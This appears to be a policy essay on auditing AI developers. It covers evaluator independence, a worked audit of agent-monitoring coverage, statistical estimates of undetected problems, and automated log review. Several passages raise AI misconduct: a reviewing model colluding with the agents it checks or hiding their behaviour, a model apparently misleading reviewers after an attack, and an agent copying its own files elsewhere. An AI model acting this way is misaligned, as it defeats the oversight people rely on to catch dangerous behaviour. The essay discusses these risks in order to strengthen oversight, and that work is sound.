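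OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the cuts affect its conclusions. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This restriction is serious because much of what the FAA's expert panel learned about pressure on Boeing's inspectors came from interviews, and Boeing might not have confirmed it.

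The teams are also small. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs said of METR's team at Anthropic that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He is probably right about the company as a whole, but six people could test a few important claims well. No findings from these embedded teams seem to be public yet.

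### One audit from start to finish

Suppose a developer's internal auditors want to test the claim that the company monitors every AI agent that can use tools. The figures below are invented, but the stages follow the process Gomez and colleagues describe. The auditors first list the company's main risks and trace how each could lead to harm. Several of the worst cases involve an agent doing something dangerous while unmonitored, so the head of audit puts monitoring in the yearly audit plan, and the board approves the plan.

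The auditors then decide what "monitor" means. They count a run, meaning one agent's work on one task, as monitored only if the company recorded it, software or a person reviewed the record, and a serious alert would have reached somebody who could stop the agent.

Next they need a list of runs to sample from. They take it from the company's records of computing power, because every run uses some. A list from the monitoring system would be missing the runs they are looking for. The computing records show 1 million runs last month, of which 5,000 were hacking tests.

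Suppose that 1,500 of the hacking tests had no monitoring and that everything else did. The unmonitored runs are then only 0.15 percent of the total. If the auditors pick 300 runs at random from the whole million, the chance that they find no unmonitored run is

0.9985³⁰⁰ ≈ 64 percent

so they would probably conclude that the claim is true. If they take 100 hacking tests, 100 other research runs and 100 coding runs, they can expect to find about 30 unmonitored ones. Sampling the riskiest work separately matters more here than taking a larger sample.

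A second auditor, who has not seen the first auditor's results, repeats the check on 60 of the 300 runs. The second auditor finds that two runs that had passed sent their alerts to an email address that nobody reads. The first auditor had confirmed that the alerts were on but not where they went, so the team checks the destination for the other runs too.

The auditors grade the finding as high because the unmonitored agents, though only 0.15 percent of the total, had instructions to hack. They report what is wrong, what harm it could cause and what they recommend. The head of research agrees to suspend unmonitored hacking tests at once and, within four weeks, to block any agent that has not registered with the monitoring system. The head of audit sends all of this to the board's audit committee. Managers may add a reply but may not change the grade.

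Whether the company must also report the monitoring gap to an authority depends on what the unmonitored agents did. The gap is not in itself a critical safety incident under the state laws, but the company now has to read the logs of those 1,500 runs and may find an incident it must report. It should also include the gap in the next summary of internal risks it sends to California, because omitting it could mislead the state.

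After four weeks, the auditors sample 300 new hacking tests. If 1 percent were still unmonitored, a sample with no failures would occur only about 5 percent of the time, so a clean result is good evidence that the gap is smaller than 1 percent. But 1 percent is still 50 runs a month, so the auditors also try to start a harmless agent without registering it, to see whether the system blocks it. They repeat both checks a few months later, since a new model or tool could easily reopen the gap.

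### Estimating what the search missed

The second auditor's back-check can't show how many problems lie outside the sample. The company can estimate that number by inserting known faults and counting how many its search finds.

Suppose the auditors secretly stage 20 harmless incidents, such as an agent using a fake password without permission. The company's search finds 14 of them, or 70 percent, along with 35 real problems. If it finds real problems at the same rate, there are 35 / 0.7 = 50 in total, and it has missed 15. But 20 staged incidents is a small sample, so the true rate could plausibly be from 46 to 88 percent, which puts the total number of real problems between about 40 and 76.

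The estimate also depends on how realistic the invented faults are. If real problems are harder to find, the search has missed more than 15 of them. The staff searching must not know what to look for, or they could prepare for the test, as KPMG's staff did for inspections. Somebody has to keep a sealed list of the invented faults so that the company doesn't report them to an authority as real. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI and METR have carried out a related exercise, a stress test of OpenAI's monitoring.

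Another method needs no invented faults. Two teams search the same records without talking to each other. Suppose one finds 20 problems, the other finds 15, and 10 of these are the same. The second team found 10 of the first team's 20 problems, which suggests that it finds about half of what is there. Its 15 problems should then be about half of the total:

estimated total = 20 × 15 / 10 = 30

Together the teams know of 20 + 15 − 10 = 25 problems, so about 5 remain.

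This calculation assumes that a problem the first team found is no easier for the second team to find than any other. In practice, some problems are obvious to everybody. Suppose 9 of the 10 shared problems were obvious. Without them, the teams found 11 and 6 problems with only one in common, so the estimate for the less obvious problems is 11 × 6 / 1 = 66. Adding back the 9 obvious ones gives a total of 75, so 50 problems remain undiscovered instead of 5. An estimate based on a single shared problem is very rough, but the first estimate of 5 could be far too low.

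Shared blind spots have the same effect. If neither team may see the logs of a secret project, or both have learned to look for the same warning signs, some problems cannot appear on either list, and the overlap between the lists makes the search look more complete than it is. Brundage and colleagues would require several teams "with no shared dependencies" at their highest level, which would reduce this error. If two teams deliberately search different places, they will rarely find the same problem, and the search will look less complete than it is.

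### What carries over from other industries

Penalizing developers for failing to look for problems, as Arlen and Kraakman recommended for employee misconduct, would give them a reason to search even when they expect bad news. But AI has no settled standard for a good search. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very hard to ensure that test results reveal much beyond the specific settings tested. A court would struggle to decide whether a developer's tests were good enough. It could more easily punish a developer for skipping a basic step, such as keeping a complete list of running agents.

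Offering a firm lower penalties for disclosing violations encourages disclosure only if the penalty is its main worry. A developer whose AI caused very large harms could face billions of dollars in lawsuits, so a discount on a $1 million fine would give it little reason to disclose. The discount should matter more for near misses, which leave no victims to sue. But serious near misses may be rare, so it could take years to learn whether developers disclose them or mostly disclose minor violations, as firms do under the EPA's Audit Policy.

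Graded reports could reduce the harm from defensive filing. Unlike a bank in Takáts's model, an AI developer could state how serious an event was and how confident it is, so that the regulator can read the most serious reports first. But AI changes so fast that a grade may not stay correct for long. If an agent copies its files to another computer but can't run there, the event may deserve a low grade at first, and a much higher one once the next model can run there. The regulator would therefore need to review old grades, and to check some low grades in case developers were understating how serious events were.

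The rule that firms should not choose their own auditors may be the hardest lesson to apply to AI. Gujarat had dozens of audit firms to assign, but frontier AI has only a few large developers and few qualified evaluators, and METR already works with both Anthropic and OpenAI. Random assignment changes little when there are only two or three candidates. Financial auditors usually treat a client that provides more than 10 or 15 percent of their fees as a threat to their independence, and Brundage and colleagues concede that AI auditors may struggle to meet such a limit. Paying auditors from a common fund would still help, because a developer could no longer punish a strict auditor by withholding its fee. Training academics as auditors, which Brundage and colleagues also suggest, would eventually make random assignment more useful.

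Staff are also less protected in a small field. Anonymity does little when only five people knew about a problem, and a researcher who loses a job at one leading developer has few others to apply to. OpenAI dismissed three employees in October for breaking its rules on sensitive information, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. Whoever is right about the dismissals, that fear would make an audit less informative. With a written rule on what they may tell evaluators, staff would at least know in advance what is safe to say.

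### Cost, secrecy and legal exposure

Audit fees are small for a large developer, but delay may cost much more. Schuett accepts that an internal audit could delay a release by weeks or months, but argues that rushing can also be expensive. Alphabet lost about $100 billion in market value after its chatbot Bard made mistakes in a public demonstration. But one fall in a share price is weak evidence that audits pay for themselves, and an auditor looking for dangerous behaviour might not have caught Bard's factual errors.

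Developers also worry that auditors could leak trade secrets or help someone steal a model. Brundage and colleagues point out that companies already show secrets to financial auditors, potential buyers and security testers under strict rules. Auditors can read the most sensitive material in a clean room, a secure workspace from which they can't copy anything. Gomez and colleagues cite a precedent from 2025, when OpenAI let Apollo examine the hidden reasoning of two models for a limited time and with a limited number of queries. A developer could still use secrecy as an excuse, so Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw an unfavourable conclusion when a company refuses access without a good reason.

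A developer might sue an auditor whose honest report lowered its share price, and auditors who fear this may avoid the riskiest systems. Brundage and colleagues propose a safe harbour that would protect auditors from such claims if they acted in good faith and followed good practice. They are much more cautious about protecting developers, who would get "something for nothing" if a shallow audit gave them broad legal protection.

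Without such protection, an honest audit could count against the developer, as it did for Coors. A regulator could reduce this problem by promising not to fine a developer for a weakness that its own auditors found and it fixed on time. The promise should not cover harm the weakness had already caused, or developers would have less reason to prevent such harm.

### Review by the developer's own models

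AI models can read a million agent runs a month, which no team of people could do. Automated review reduces the effort of searching enough to cover every run, and it can find problems within hours instead of at the next yearly audit. Schuett expects auditors to use such tools, as do Gomez and colleagues.

Even a low rate of false alarms produces many of them when a million runs are reviewed. Suppose 100 of the million runs contain a real problem. The reviewing model flags 90 of these, along with 1 percent of the harmless runs, or about 10,000. Fewer than one flag in a hundred then points to a real problem. If a person needs ten minutes to check each flag, the work takes about 1,700 hours a month, or roughly ten full-time jobs. A developer that passed every flag to a regulator to be safe would be filing about 10,000 defensive reports a month, a number few banks could match.

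Better software would help a great deal. If the model wrongly flagged only one harmless run in 10,000, there would be about 100 false alarms, and nearly half of all flags would be correct. Having a second model check the first one's flags could achieve this, but only if the two models make different mistakes.

If the same company trained a reviewing model and the agents it checks in similar ways, the reviewer could share their faults and fail to flag behaviour that it would produce itself. It might even help to hide that behaviour. The outside reviewers of the Hugging Face attack could not rule out that GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, had misled them. Gomez and colleagues warn that automated audit tools need oversight of their own, which could lead to an endless chain of tools checking other tools.

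People can interrupt the chain by reading some of the runs that the model did not flag, but this works poorly for rare problems. In the example, the model missed 10 problems among about 990,000 unflagged runs, so a person reading 1,000 of them at random would have only a 1 percent chance of finding one. Inserted faults are a better test because the auditors know where they are. Having another developer's model review the riskiest runs should also help, and a clean room could keep those runs confidential. If two teams rely on the same model to search the logs, they will find and miss many of the same problems, and their estimate of how many remain will be misleadingly close to zero.
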